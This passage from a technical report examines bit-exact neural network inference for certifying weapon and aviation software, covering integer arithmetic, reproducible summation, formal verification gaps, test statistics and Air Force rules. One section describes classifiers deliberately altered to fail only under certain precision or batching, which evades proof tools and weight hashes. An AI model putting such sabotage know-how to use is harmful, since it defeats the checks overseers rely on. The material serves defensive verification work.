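Both programs use only integers, and each gives the same result every time. But they disagree by one unit of output, or 0.05, which is far more than a typical FP32 rounding difference. A specification for cross-platform reproducibility must therefore state the stored multiplier, the number of rounding steps, the rule for ties, and what happens to results outside the range from −128 to 127. It must also say how the program breaks ties between logits, because two labels often get the same score when only 256 scores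 exist. (A developer can avoid most such ties by comparing the 32-bit totals of the last layer directly.)

Among the other steps, replacing negative values with zero is already exact, but averaging involves division, so it needs a rounding rule. For an exponential or other curved function with an 8-bit input, the developer can calculate all 256 possible results in advance and store them in a table, which removes the dependence on a math library.

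A network that a supplier calls "8-bit" may still use floating-point arithmetic. Many programs store weights in eight bits to save memory but convert them to floating point before multiplying. Others multiply with integers but rescale in floating point. Both kinds can have the rounding differences described earlier.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Rounding every weight and intermediate value to one of 256 levels might lower an image classifier's accuracy by a percentage point or two, though training the network with the rounding already in place usually reduces the loss. Rounding also changes the network, so tests of the floating-point original don't carry over to the integer version. The integer version needs a quarter of the memory of FP32, and small processors often run integer arithmetic faster than floating point.

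Large language models are less suited to this approach. GPUs can multiply matrices of 8-bit integers and add the products exactly, but attention and normalisation normally use floating point, so developers would have to write integer versions of both.

### Reproducible summation

Floating-point sums can also be independent of order if every number is first rounded to a common grid. Demmel and Nguyen (2015) developed a method of this kind in *Parallel Reproducible Summation*.

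The toy network from the start shows the idea. Its processor keeps four significant digits, and the launch logit is the sum of 1000, 0.04 and −1000. Suppose the program keeps two separate totals, one for whole units and one for thousandths, and splits every number between them:

| Number | Whole units | Thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 40 |
| −1000 | −1000 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 40 |

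Each column contains only whole numbers small enough for the processor to add exactly, so the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. The program then combines the columns in a fixed order and gets 0.04. Processors A and B, which disagreed about this image before, now both report a launch.

The method still rounds. A term of 0.0404 would lose its last digit because the second column has no place for it. But the program rounds each number separately before any addition, so the loss doesn't depend on the order of addition. The columns also need spare digits so that long sums don't overflow. Real versions work in binary and periodically move the excess into a higher column.

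Demmel and Nguyen estimate that a reproducible sum takes about seven floating-point operations per number, compared with one for an ordinary sum. The result is the same for any number of processors and on any platform that rounds to the nearest number as IEEE 754 specifies. The processors need to exchange partial results only once.

For neural networks, the larger drawback is that GPU matrix circuits can't do reproducible summation, because their way of adding products is built into the hardware. A program would have to use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which are many times slower for matrix multiplication. Reproducible summation is more practical for a small network on a CPU, or for the few sums in a larger system that combine results from a changing number of processors. It covers only sums, so products, exponentials and other functions must also be made to give the same results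 on each platform.

### Generated C code

For a small network, a developer can avoid the general-purpose toolkits altogether and turn the trained network into a plain C program. The core of each layer is then a loop such as this:

```c
float sum = bias;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    float product = weight[i] * input[i];
    sum = sum + product;
}
```

The program adds the products in order, from first to last, on every run. It has no scheduler, no choice of kernel and no batching. A reviewer can read the order of the additions in the source code.

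In 2022, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues presented ACETONE, a framework for safety-critical systems that generates C code of this kind from a description of a trained network. The code preserves the trained model's behaviour and is simple enough for a separate tool to calculate its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run on a given processor. GPU inference servers such as vLLM have no comparable bound.

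On one processor with one compiled file, such a program gives the same bits every time. Getting the same bits on a different processor takes more work. A compiler may combine the multiplication and the addition into a fused multiply-add, and the widely used GCC compiler does so by default where the processor allows it. The developer has to turn this off, along with any "fast math" option. Some processors also replace extremely small numbers with zero, and both processors must handle these numbers the same way. If the network uses exponentials, the developer should include the source code for them instead of calling the platform's math library. With all of this fixed, two processors that comply with IEEE 754 should produce the same bits.

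The loop is slow because each addition has to wait for the one before it. On a processor that completes 100 million multiplications and additions per second, a classifier that needs 10 million would take a tenth of a second per image, and a language model with eight billion weights would take about 80 seconds per token.

Developers can recover some speed without changing any bits. If a processor can handle four numbers at once, the program can compute four different outputs side by side, each with its own sum in the original order, but it must not split a single sum into four partial sums. Integer-only arithmetic removes this restriction, and combining it with generated C code is probably the simplest way to make a small classifier reproducible across platforms.

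### Networks in programmable logic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. The designer builds adders in hardware and connects them, and the wiring fixes the order of the additions. A clock moves data from one stage to the next, so a well-designed circuit gives the same result after the same number of clock cycles every time, unless it shares memory with something that could delay it.

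Designers usually choose integers here as well, and they can give each number exactly as many bits as it needs. A sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit integers can't exceed 16,384,000 in size, so a 25-bit accumulator can always hold it. The source design states every width and rounding step, so it should give the same bits on another manufacturer's chip. Floating-point circuits are less certain to match, because designers often take them from a manufacturer's library and two libraries may round differently.

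The designer can also simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer and compare every output bit with the chip's. Most tests can then run without the chip, which makes large numbers of them easier to run.

An FPGA has limited space. A classifier with 100,000 8-bit weights needs about 100 kilobytes, which can fit in the chip's own memory. A network with billions of weights needs external memory, which makes its timing much less predictable. Development also takes longer than for software, and changing the network can require redesigning and rechecking the circuit. Radiation can also flip a bit in the chip's configuration memory, which can alter the circuit itself, not just one number.

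### The methods compared

The table assumes that the hardware works correctly. Cross-platform reproducibility includes running on a different number of processors.

| Method | Run-to-run determinism | Batch invariance | Cross-platform reproducibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic toolkit settings | Yes, for the operations they cover | No | No | Usually small at inference |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Yes, where tests confirm it | No | 24% to 55% more time (Qwen3-8B, H200) |
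| Padding to a fixed shape (CoRun) | Yes | Yes, for tokens | No | Computation wasted on dummies |
| Tree-based kernels | Yes | Yes, with batch-invariant kernels | Only across one, two, four or eight GPUs of the same type | Replaces the standard matrix library |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for tokens but not timing | Yes, for tokens | No | 2% lower throughput with one of 11 requests checked (Llama-3.1-8B, H100) |
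| LayerCast | No, but differences are rarer | No, but differences are rarer | No, but differences are rarer | More memory than BF16, and probably close to FP32's running time |
| Integer-only arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the specification covers rescaling | Some accuracy |
| Reproducible summation | Yes, for sums | Yes, for sums | Yes, for sums | About seven operations per number instead of one |
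| Generated C code | Yes | Yes, because it runs one input at a time | Yes, with IEEE 754 processors and strict compiler settings | Too slow for large models |
| Programmable logic | Yes | Yes, if each input has its own fixed calculation | Yes, with integers | Limited size and long development |

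## Proofs and tests when the fielded network computes differently

A proof or test of a neural network provides evidence about one particular computation. If the fielded processor rounds differently or adds numbers in a different order, someone has to show that the evidence still applies.

### What a proof tool does

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set. The rest of this section calls it a proof tool, because "verifier" has so far meant a person. The property researchers study most is robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to an input changes the label the network gives it. Tests can't establish robustness, because even a small neighbourhood of one image contains too many images to run.

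A proof tool can instead bound the network's outputs for a whole range of values at once. Suppose a one-pixel network computes *h* = 2*x* − 0.5 from the brightness *x*, replaces a negative *h* with zero, and has a launch logit of 3*h* and a glare logit fixed at 1. The image has a brightness of 0.6, and the team wants to know whether any brightness from 0.55 to 0.65 would change the label. Over that range *h* lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the launch logit between 1.8 and 2.4. The launch logit exceeds the glare logit by at least 0.8, so this one calculation shows that no brightness in the range changes the label.

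In a real network the computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, because the tool treats related values as if they could vary independently. The tool may then fail to prove a true property. A tool is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Complete tools become very slow on large networks, so many tools are sound but not complete.

A robustness proof doesn't establish that the network's label is right. If the network mistakes a launch for glare, the tool may well prove that the network makes the same mistake on every similar image.

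### Why a correct proof can be wrong about the processor

Most proof tools use real-number arithmetic and ignore the processor's rounding. In the toy network from the start, exact arithmetic puts launch (0.04) ahead of glare (0.02), so a tool would prove that the answer is "launch". Processor A rounds to four digits and answers "glare". The proof is correct for exact arithmetic but doesn't cover the calculation that processor A performs.

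Some tools do track rounding, by keeping a lower limit and an upper limit for each sum and rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In processor A's order, 1000 + 0.04 lies between 1000 and 1001, so the launch logit lies between 0 and 1. That range includes 0, which is what A computes, so the tool correctly does not prove "launch". But if the tool follows processor B's order, 1000 − 1000 is exactly 0 and the logit is exactly 0.04. The tool then proves "launch", which holds on B but not on A.

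Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a tool theoretically sound if the bounds it computes always contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result that the deployed program might compute. They prove that a tool can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, even for a plain sum of constants. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call much the same problem the implementation gap.

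### Proofs that researchers have contradicted

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the gap affects ordinary trained networks. They trained two small classifiers, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10, and took 32 images from each set that a complete proof tool called MIPVerify had certified as robust. They adjusted each image's brightness until the tool could only just certify it. Then they searched for a nearby image that PyTorch would label differently, with each of five of PyTorch's ways of computing a convolution. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases, although MIPVerify had certified that none existed.

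They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases when a GPU used Winograd's method, and in 8 of 64 when the same GPU used plain matrix multiplication.

These rates don't measure how often a proof would fail in service, because Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what the tool could certify. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports contradictions for unaltered test images too. But Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched around every certified test image for three normally trained FP32 classifiers and found no contradiction for changes of the usual size. He used a different kind of proof tool, with more slack, and considered only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The problem therefore looks rare for normally trained FP32 networks, though a real-number proof doesn't guarantee that.

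To show how a network could be sabotaged, Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of an MNIST classifier, each designed to behave normally or badly depending on the precision or the order of the additions. One version got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, got 0.11% right when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. Each version's weights were the same in both settings, so a hash of them would have matched.

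The team then ran ten proof-tool configurations on the first 100 test images. Every configuration detected the easiest order-dependent version, but none detected the precision-dependent version or the hardest order-dependent one. The hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the team tried, so it is stronger evidence of a weakness in the proof tools than of a working attack.

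An NSCCA team can in principle defend against this fairly easily by testing the network on the fielded configuration, where a classifier that gets almost everything wrong would fail its first test. The danger comes from testing in large batches on a data-centre GPU and then fielding the network on something else. An alteration that affected only a few images would be much harder to notice.

### Adding room for rounding

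A team that proves slightly more than it needs, to allow for rounding error, has to base that margin on a proven limit on the error. Jia and Rinard reject proving, for instance, that no change of up to 0.1 matters and then claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the extra 0.00001 is enough for the network in question.

Murray supplies such a limit for a proof method based on a Lipschitz constant, which is a number *L* such that the margin changes by at most *L* times the size of the change in the input. In exact arithmetic, an image is robust to changes of size *ε* if its margin exceeds *Lε*. Murray's version requires

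margin − *Lε* − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

where *E*₁ is the most that rounding can shift the margin of the image itself, and *E*₂ is the most that it can shift the margin of any image within *ε*. The check needs both terms, since the processor rounds when it computes the margin that the tool observes and rounds again, differently, when it meets the altered image. For example, with a margin of 0.9, *L* = 2 and *ε* = 0.3, the exact check passes with 0.3 to spare. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are 0.05 each, 0.2 is left and the certificate stands. If they are 0.2 each, the result is −0.1 and the tool has to refuse.

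Murray calculates the *E* terms layer by layer, with a formula much like the earlier *W d*ᵢₙ + *r*. The error bound holds for any order of addition, so the certificate doesn't depend on how many cores share a sum. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, first with a real-number proof, then with the rounding limit, and then with a limit that he tightened by measuring a more precise (64-bit) run of the same network.

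| Task | Real numbers | With rounding limit | With measured limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

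The loss is modest except on CIFAR-10. The limit on rounding error grows with the total size of the numbers in the input, and a CIFAR-10 image contains so many numbers that their total is large compared with the change the tool has to cover. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses only about one point.

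If the team sets *ε* to zero, the check tests whether the label for one image stays the same for every order of addition. It takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. The result covers only the images that the team has checked and, with a positive *ε*, their neighbours.

The method has limits that matter for the hardware described earlier. It certified nothing in FP16 and would presumably do no better in BF16, which is less precise. It covers only fully connected layers without exponentials, on a processor that rounds as IEEE 754 specifies, so it doesn't cover Winograd's method or matrix circuits whose rounding the manufacturer leaves unspecified. A proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) has checked the theory, but not the Python program that does the certifying.

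### Proving things about the program that will run

The proof can also follow the deployed calculation exactly. Szász and colleagues show that the method of lower and upper limits is practically sound if the program always adds in one order and the tool uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the tool has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is computationally intractable in general. Run-to-run determinism therefore makes both proofs and tests easier. Such a proof covers only one order of addition, so the team has to redo it after re-hosting unless the new processor keeps that order.

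Integer-only arithmetic mostly removes the difficulty, because the tool can compute the same whole numbers as the chip. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach. However, the proof has to be about the integer network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites earlier work in which proofs for floating-point networks didn't always hold for their quantised (integer) versions. Researchers now try to bound the difference between the two, as in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026).

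A team could also run a general software verifier on the generated C code. These tools model the behavior of C and IEEE 754, so they can catch errors that a real-number proof can't. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of one that takes more computation. SoftSign computes *x* / (|*x*| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never falls as *x* rises. But in FP32 it gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger 15.0000029.

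However, the tools aren't ready for whole networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers, from single functions up to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, a tool gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong one on 3%, and no usable verdict on the rest. Roughly one verdict in five was wrong, which is a poor basis for a safety case. The tools had trouble with anything larger than a single layer, and giving them the source code of the mathematical functions hardly helped. The tools have improved unevenly since 2018. For now, a team might use them on the rescaling step or an activation function and check the whole network in some other way.

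### How many tests without a failure

Tests do not require a model of the arithmetic, because they run the real program, including its rounding. However, they give only a statistical limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that it passes *N* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the team needs enough tests that a network with a rate of *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

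(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a rate of one in a thousand, this gives 2,995 tests. For one in a million it gives about three million, and for one in a billion about three billion, which would take 95 years at one test per second. The 10,000 passed tests in the earlier example support a rate below about one in 3,300. If the network fails one test, the number required for one in a thousand rises to about 4,700.

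The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the inputs the network will receive in service, and that the team knows the right answer to each test. Three thousand consecutive frames from one satellite pass are nearly the same image, so they might count as only a handful of independent tests.

### Moving to a platform that sometimes disagrees

Now suppose the program office re-hosts the network, and the new platform gives a different label on a fraction *q* of inputs. When the new platform is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagree. The new failure rate is therefore at most

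*p* + *q*

It will often be lower, since some disagreements correct an old mistake, but the office can't count on that.

Suppose the old platform passed 2,995 tests, so *p* is below 0.001. The team runs 30,000 recorded images through both platforms and finds no disagreements. By the same formula, *q* is below 0.0001, and the new platform's failure rate is below 0.0011. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has only 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% takes about 3,700 tests and 36,900 comparisons. If the team had found six disagreements, the observed *q* would be 0.0002, but the 95% limit would be about 0.0004.

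The bound is useful mainly because *q* is easy to measure. The team can compare two labels without knowing the correct one, so it can use any recorded images, including ones that no expert has examined. If the original test images are still available and few, rerunning them on the new platform is simpler and makes the *p* + *q* bound unnecessary.

A measured *q* holds only for the mixture of inputs in the measurement. Disagreements concentrate on images with a small margin. Suppose the platforms disagree on one clear image in 100,000 but on one faint image in 50. If 1% of the recorded images are faint, *q* comes out at about 0.0002. If the sensor ages and 20% of the images become faint, *q* rises to about 0.004, nearly 20 times as much, without any change to the network or the processors. (The failure rate *p* would probably rise as well.)

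An overall figure can also hide disagreements on the images that matter most. If one image in 10,000 shows a launch, two platforms could disagree about every launch and still have a *q* of 0.0001. The team would have to measure *q* separately on launch images.

Cross-platform reproducibility guarantees that *q* is zero on every input, including rare inputs and any that an adversary chooses to show the sensor, whereas no amount of sampling can establish that *q* is zero on all of them.

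### Agreement within a tolerance

A program office that can't get identical bits can require the fielded network's outputs to stay within a stated distance of the reference network's. For a classifier, the specification might limit each logit's difference from its reference value to a tolerance *t*. By the margin condition, both networks then give the same label whenever the reference margin exceeds 2*t*.

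Designers can build on this by having the system refer an image to a person whenever its margin is 2*t* or less. Two platforms might then disagree about whether to refer an image, but one could never report "launch" while the other reported "glare". The system would refer very few images if *t* were 0.001, but it might refer a great many with BF16 logits, where the last bit alone can be worth 0.125.

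Differences within tolerance can add up each time a network is re-hosted, which can't happen if every version is bit-exact. If the second processor is within 0.001 of the first, and the third within 0.001 of the second, the third may be as much as 0.002 away from the first. An office that re-hosts a network several times over a weapon's life should compare each new version with the original.

The tolerance can also apply to individual operations. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for checking neural network results on hardware from different vendors without requiring identical bits. Each operation has its own acceptable range, which combines a theoretical rounding bound with measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, the protocol narrows the dispute to one operation, and they check only that. They can keep using the fast standard kernels. However, the protocol accepts anything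 inside the range, including a small deliberate change that a bit-for-bit comparison would flag.

### How civil aviation handles the step to the aircraft

Civil aviation regulators face the same problem, because engineers train a network on one machine and fly it on another. The most detailed guidance is in two unfinished documents. One is the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing the other, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

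Both split development into two cycles. Engineers first train the network and verify it on a test set, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the joint standard's main aim for the second cycle is "semantics preservation", which means the implemented network keeps the meaning of the trained one. A written description of the model, independent of any training toolkit, connects the two cycles.

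The guidance leaves open how closely the numbers must match. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, propose four levels of description:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions |
| SL1 | Also the number formats, and what happens on overflow |
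| SL2 | Also the order of every operation, and the approximation used for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | Also which circuit does each operation and how it rounds, including any fused multiply-add |

A match at SL3 gives identical bits. Below SL3, the team works with an error budget. Suppose a network estimates distance and the requirement allows an error of at most 10 metres on the test set. If the trained network's largest error is 8.5 metres, the implemented network can differ from it by up to 1.5 metres on any test input and still meet the requirement. If the trained network already uses the full 10 metres, the budget is zero and the implementation has to reproduce its outputs exactly. A team can therefore avoid needing bit-exactness, the strictest case, by training a network that beats its requirement.

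For image classifiers, the budget is the number of correct answers that may be at risk. If the requirement is 9,600 correct answers out of 10,000 and the trained network gets 9,700, the budget is 100. The team counts the correctly classified images whose margin is small enough for the permitted difference to change the answer. If there are 60, the implementation passes.

Valot and colleagues applied the method to several industrial networks and found that versions with reduced precision or on embedded hardware could still satisfy the original requirements. However, the budget has the same weakness as a measured *q*, because the team checks the difference only on the test set. Under aviation guidance, developers try to control this weakness by defining an operational design domain, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes as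 the conditions under which the learned component must operate. They can then at least compare the test set with a written list of conditions.

None of this is settled law. EASA followed its concept paper with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA includes robustness testing and configuration control in the evidence it expects.

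SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot on the joint standard and gives June 2026 as the planned publication date. Neither body appears to have published the standard by October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target of June 2027 for a document of supporting information.

The first issue of the standard would also cover only networks that engineers train in advance on labelled examples and that don't change in service. Aviation ranks failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a developer may not use the standard if the safety assessment requires more rigour than a major failure would.

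## Whether bit-exact inference makes a network certifiable

Bit-exact inference helps a network meet the Air Force's rules on repeatable execution, but weapon software must also meet many other rules. Two hypothetical designs show how much the other rules matter.

### Two designs against the rules

The first is a small classifier that labels 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. It uses 8-bit integers, and a tool has translated it into C. It runs alone on a single-core processor, with its weights stored as constants in read-only memory.

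The other is a large language model on a cluster of GPU servers. The operator runs it in a deterministic mode, with batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding.

The table applies the main rules of the Department of the Air Force's software manual to each network as if it decided when to send a safing command, so that every rule applies. Giving a language model that job would not be sensible. "Open" means that the answer depends on how the Safety Center interprets the rule.

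| Rule | Small classifier in C | Language model on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Only certified files in the field (8.3.3) | Meets | Meets, since a hash works on files of any size |
| Same memory map on every run (9.2.5) | Meets | Fails as usually built, because the software compiles or selects kernels at run time |
| No memory allocation after start-up (8.15.5) | Meets | Fails as usually built, though developers could reserve the memory in advance |
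| No non-deterministic execution sequences (8.16.2) | Meets | Fails, because the servers and GPUs assign work at run time, even if the output never changes |
| Ada, C or C++ (9.2.2) | Meets | Fails, because much of the serving program is in Python |
| No general-purpose computer may impact critical signals (9.6.2) | Meets | Fails |
| Outside source code available and fully reviewed (8.2.9) | Meets, because it uses no outside library | Fails if any library comes only in compiled form |
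| No unused code (8.15.1) | Meets | Fails as usually built, because the serving program has features this job never needs |
| Source code that verifiers can easily audit (4.4.3.1) | Open: the loops are readable, but the weights aren't | Fails |
| Safety requirements traced through design, code and tests (8.2.3) | Open | Open in theory, hopeless in practice |
| Authorized functions "and nothing else" (4.6.4) | Open: it can only output a label, but the label may be wrong | Fails in practice, because nobody can rule out every unwanted text |

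Several of the language model's failures are unrelated to determinism. Paragraph 9.2.2 requires a standardized and mature programming language, and the evidence should show that the developer used Ada, C or C++. Paragraph 9.6.2 bars general-purpose computers because their operating systems generally can't guarantee that a task finishes on time. A deterministic mode doesn't change the programming language or the computer. Engineers could rewrite the model in C for an embedded processor, but the earlier estimate for such a program was about 80 seconds per token, which is too slow for a safing command.

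The small classifier meets every rule about execution. Its developer should still declare the weight arrays as constants, because generated C often keeps weights in global arrays and the manual bans global variables. The processor also needs a hardware watchdog timer, which detects a program that has stopped responding, and memory that corrects single-bit errors. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical* describes Aidge, a European platform intended to generate both source code for small devices and evidence for certification.

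The classifier's remaining problems all concern its weights. Under the manual, source code should be intelligible and easy to audit, even if a tool generated it. If the tool writes 100,000 weights into a C file, they are arguably generated source code, and nobody can understand them by reading. Moving them to a separate data file arguably leaves only a page or two of readable loops under the rule, but the network is identical. A certifier would do better to consider the purpose of the audit, which is to let reviewers see what the software will do. They can't see that by reading the weights in either file.

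### What identical output gives a certifier

Exact replay is most valuable after a failure. Suppose the classifier labels a reflection as a launch during an exercise, and the system has recorded the image and the logits. Engineers run the image again on a healthy board of the same type. If the new logits match the recorded ones bit for bit, the error comes from the network or its program, and the engineers can repeat the run to trace it layer by layer. If any bits differ, they should suspect a hardware fault or a corrupted file. Without bit-exact inference, ordinary rounding could also cause the difference.

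Recording the inputs takes little storage, about 68 megabytes a day for one 784-byte image per second. A network that carries information from one image to the next, such as a tracker, also needs its internal state recorded.

Replay is less straightforward between the developer and the verifiers in a nuclear certification because, under the manual, the verifiers' error reports shouldn't reveal which test procedures found the errors. Handing over the failing image might reveal the procedure, so the developer may have to find another image that triggers the same fault.

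Bit-exact inference also allows regression tests with no tolerance. Suppose an update to other software forces the developer to rebuild the classifier. The developer runs it on 10,000 stored images, hashes all the logits and compares the hash with the one from the certified version. The test fails if even one bit differs, so nobody has to decide whether a difference of 0.0003 is rounding or a new defect.

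Checking that the program in the proof and the deployed program give identical bits can catch mistakes in conventions as well as in arithmetic. For example, networks often pad the edges of an image before filtering it, and two programs may pad differently. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that a robustness proof for the wrong padding convention is still valid, but it covers a computation that nobody intended to run. If the two programs' outputs match bit for bit on thousands of images, such a mistake is unlikely.

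A certifier can already detect any unapproved change to the program or weights by checking the file hash. Comparing outputs can also reveal changes outside the files, such as a processor setting that replaces very small numbers with zero. A weapon system could run a few stored images at start-up and compare the output bits with recorded ones. This check can't replace the hash, because it catches only changes that affect the outputs for those images. A saboteur might make the network fail on one particular image without changing the output for any stored image.

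### Tracing requirements

In conventional software, engineers can usually point to the code that meets a requirement. If the software must not issue a launch signal without two human affirmations, a reviewer can find the lines that check for them. The manual requires developers to trace nuclear surety requirements to the lowest unit of the software, typically a function or procedure.

The functions in a network's code are the same few loops whatever the network has learned. Every requirement about labels, such as "never label sunlight on clouds as a launch", therefore traces to the same multiplication loop and the whole file of weights. If a test shows that the network breaks one of these requirements, the developer can't use the trace to find which weights to change.

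The manual's preferred check for unused code, statement coverage testing, has a similar weakness. Engineers record which statements run during the tests and look for any that never run. A conventional program needs many tests to reach all its branches, but the small classifier executes nearly all its statements on the first image, so it could reach almost full coverage with almost all of its behavior untested.

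A lenient certifier might accept a trace from each requirement to the whole network and to the training images and tests for that requirement. This fits the word "typically", but it is much weaker evidence than a trace to ten lines of code. *Spec2Weights* (2026) instead uses a language model to write a small network's weights directly from a specification. Each network comes with a certificate that states the inputs and arithmetic for which it is exact. This suits tasks whose rules can be written down, but engineers usually train a network because they can't write the rules down.

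### Inputs that nobody has tested

The manual accepts exhaustive testing for wear-levelling, but the small classifier has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs, too many to test them all. A billion computers, each testing a billion images per second, would cover about 10²⁷ inputs in 30 years.

Real inputs also almost never repeat. If sensor noise changes only the last bit of each pixel at random, one unchanging scene can produce 2⁷⁸⁴ different images, or about 10²³⁶. Run-to-run determinism makes the recorded tests repeatable, but the weapon will almost certainly never receive an image identical to one the verifiers tested. Conclusions about new images have to come from the statistical tests and proofs described earlier. The proofs require rare skills, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) says that practitioners therefore rely mainly on testing.

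Exhaustive testing is practical when a network has very few inputs. Two 16-bit sensor readings have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, which a processor running 10,000 per second could test in about five days. Testing each combination once is enough only if inference is deterministic, so that a second run can't produce a different output.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses exhaustive testing for aircraft collision avoidance. An optimization produces the rules of ACAS X, a new avoidance system, as a table of situations and advice. Even a heavily reduced version of this table takes more than two gigabytes, while the latest versions of one current flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

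The team worked with two simplified, open-source versions of the system. They trained small networks to reproduce the tables, then ran each network at every point in the grid of situations. The best designs gave the right advice for at least 97% of the data. A separate lookup table stores the right answers for the rest, and the program checks it before using the network. The combination matches the original table at every grid point and, for horizontal manoeuvres, takes almost a thousand times less space.

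This design depends on reproducibility. The lookup table lists the errors that the network made during the check. Without bit-exact inference, the aircraft's processor could round differently, and the network could make an error that isn't on the list. The program would then pass on the wrong advice.

The guarantee applies only at grid points, and a real aircraft's readings usually fall between them. A designer could round each reading to the nearest grid point before running the network, but the result would depend on whether the grid was fine enough. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that used proof tools to cover the space between points. The study divided a reduced version of the problem, with fixed speeds and a single time value, into 304,000 boxes.

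The same method wouldn't work for an image classifier, even if there were few enough possible images to check them all. The method needs a table that defines the right answer for every situation, which exists for collision avoidance but not for pictures of missile launches.

### Is identical output necessary?

Aviation research gives good support to the view that a network needs much more than fixed behavior to be certified. A NASA report focuses on networks whose weights no longer change after training, and it mostly identifies the other evidence a certifier would need. A report sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says that traditional certification, which judges software largely by its development process, isn't sufficient for AI. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fits learned components into conventional methods for selected uses, but only where aviation would rank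 a failure as major or less severe.

It is less clear whether a certifier needs identical bits. Military Embedded Systems' *AI and ML add complexity to military avionics safety certification* reports that commercial aircraft are not allowed to use AI whose decision logic changes in real time. That rule excludes networks that learn in flight, but a network with frozen weights could still qualify despite small rounding differences.

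Supporters of bounded variation can make a good argument from sensor noise. One brightness step of an 8-bit pixel is about 0.4% of the full range, while a single FP32 rounding error is at most 0.000006% of the number. Since a classifier has to cope with noise in every pixel, rounding may seem too small to matter. Valot and colleagues take a similar, practical position, letting an aircraft's network differ from the trained one within an error budget. *TAO* likewise accepts any result within a calculated range.

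A recorded image includes the sensor noise, so engineers can replay exactly what the network received. Rounding that varies between runs happens after the recording, so an investigator could have the right image, program and weights and still not reproduce the failure. Comparing the sizes of the two disturbances is also of little use for images with a very small margin, where either one can change the label.

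Identical output therefore isn't necessary for safety. A proven limit on rounding error, combined with the earlier scheme of referring small-margin images to a person, would prevent conflicting labels. But the Air Force manual contains no tolerance that a program office could cite. For a small network, using integer arithmetic is probably easier than defending a tolerance. Proving a limit on rounding error makes more sense for a network that would lose too much accuracy or speed with integer arithmetic.

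*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) favors yes-or-no certification where it is achievable, but argues that assurance about a user's exchange with a language model can only be probabilistic because the exchange is inherently non-deterministic. A deterministic mode weakens this reason, since the same prompt then gives the same answer. The conclusion still holds because nobody can, in practice, list or test every prompt.

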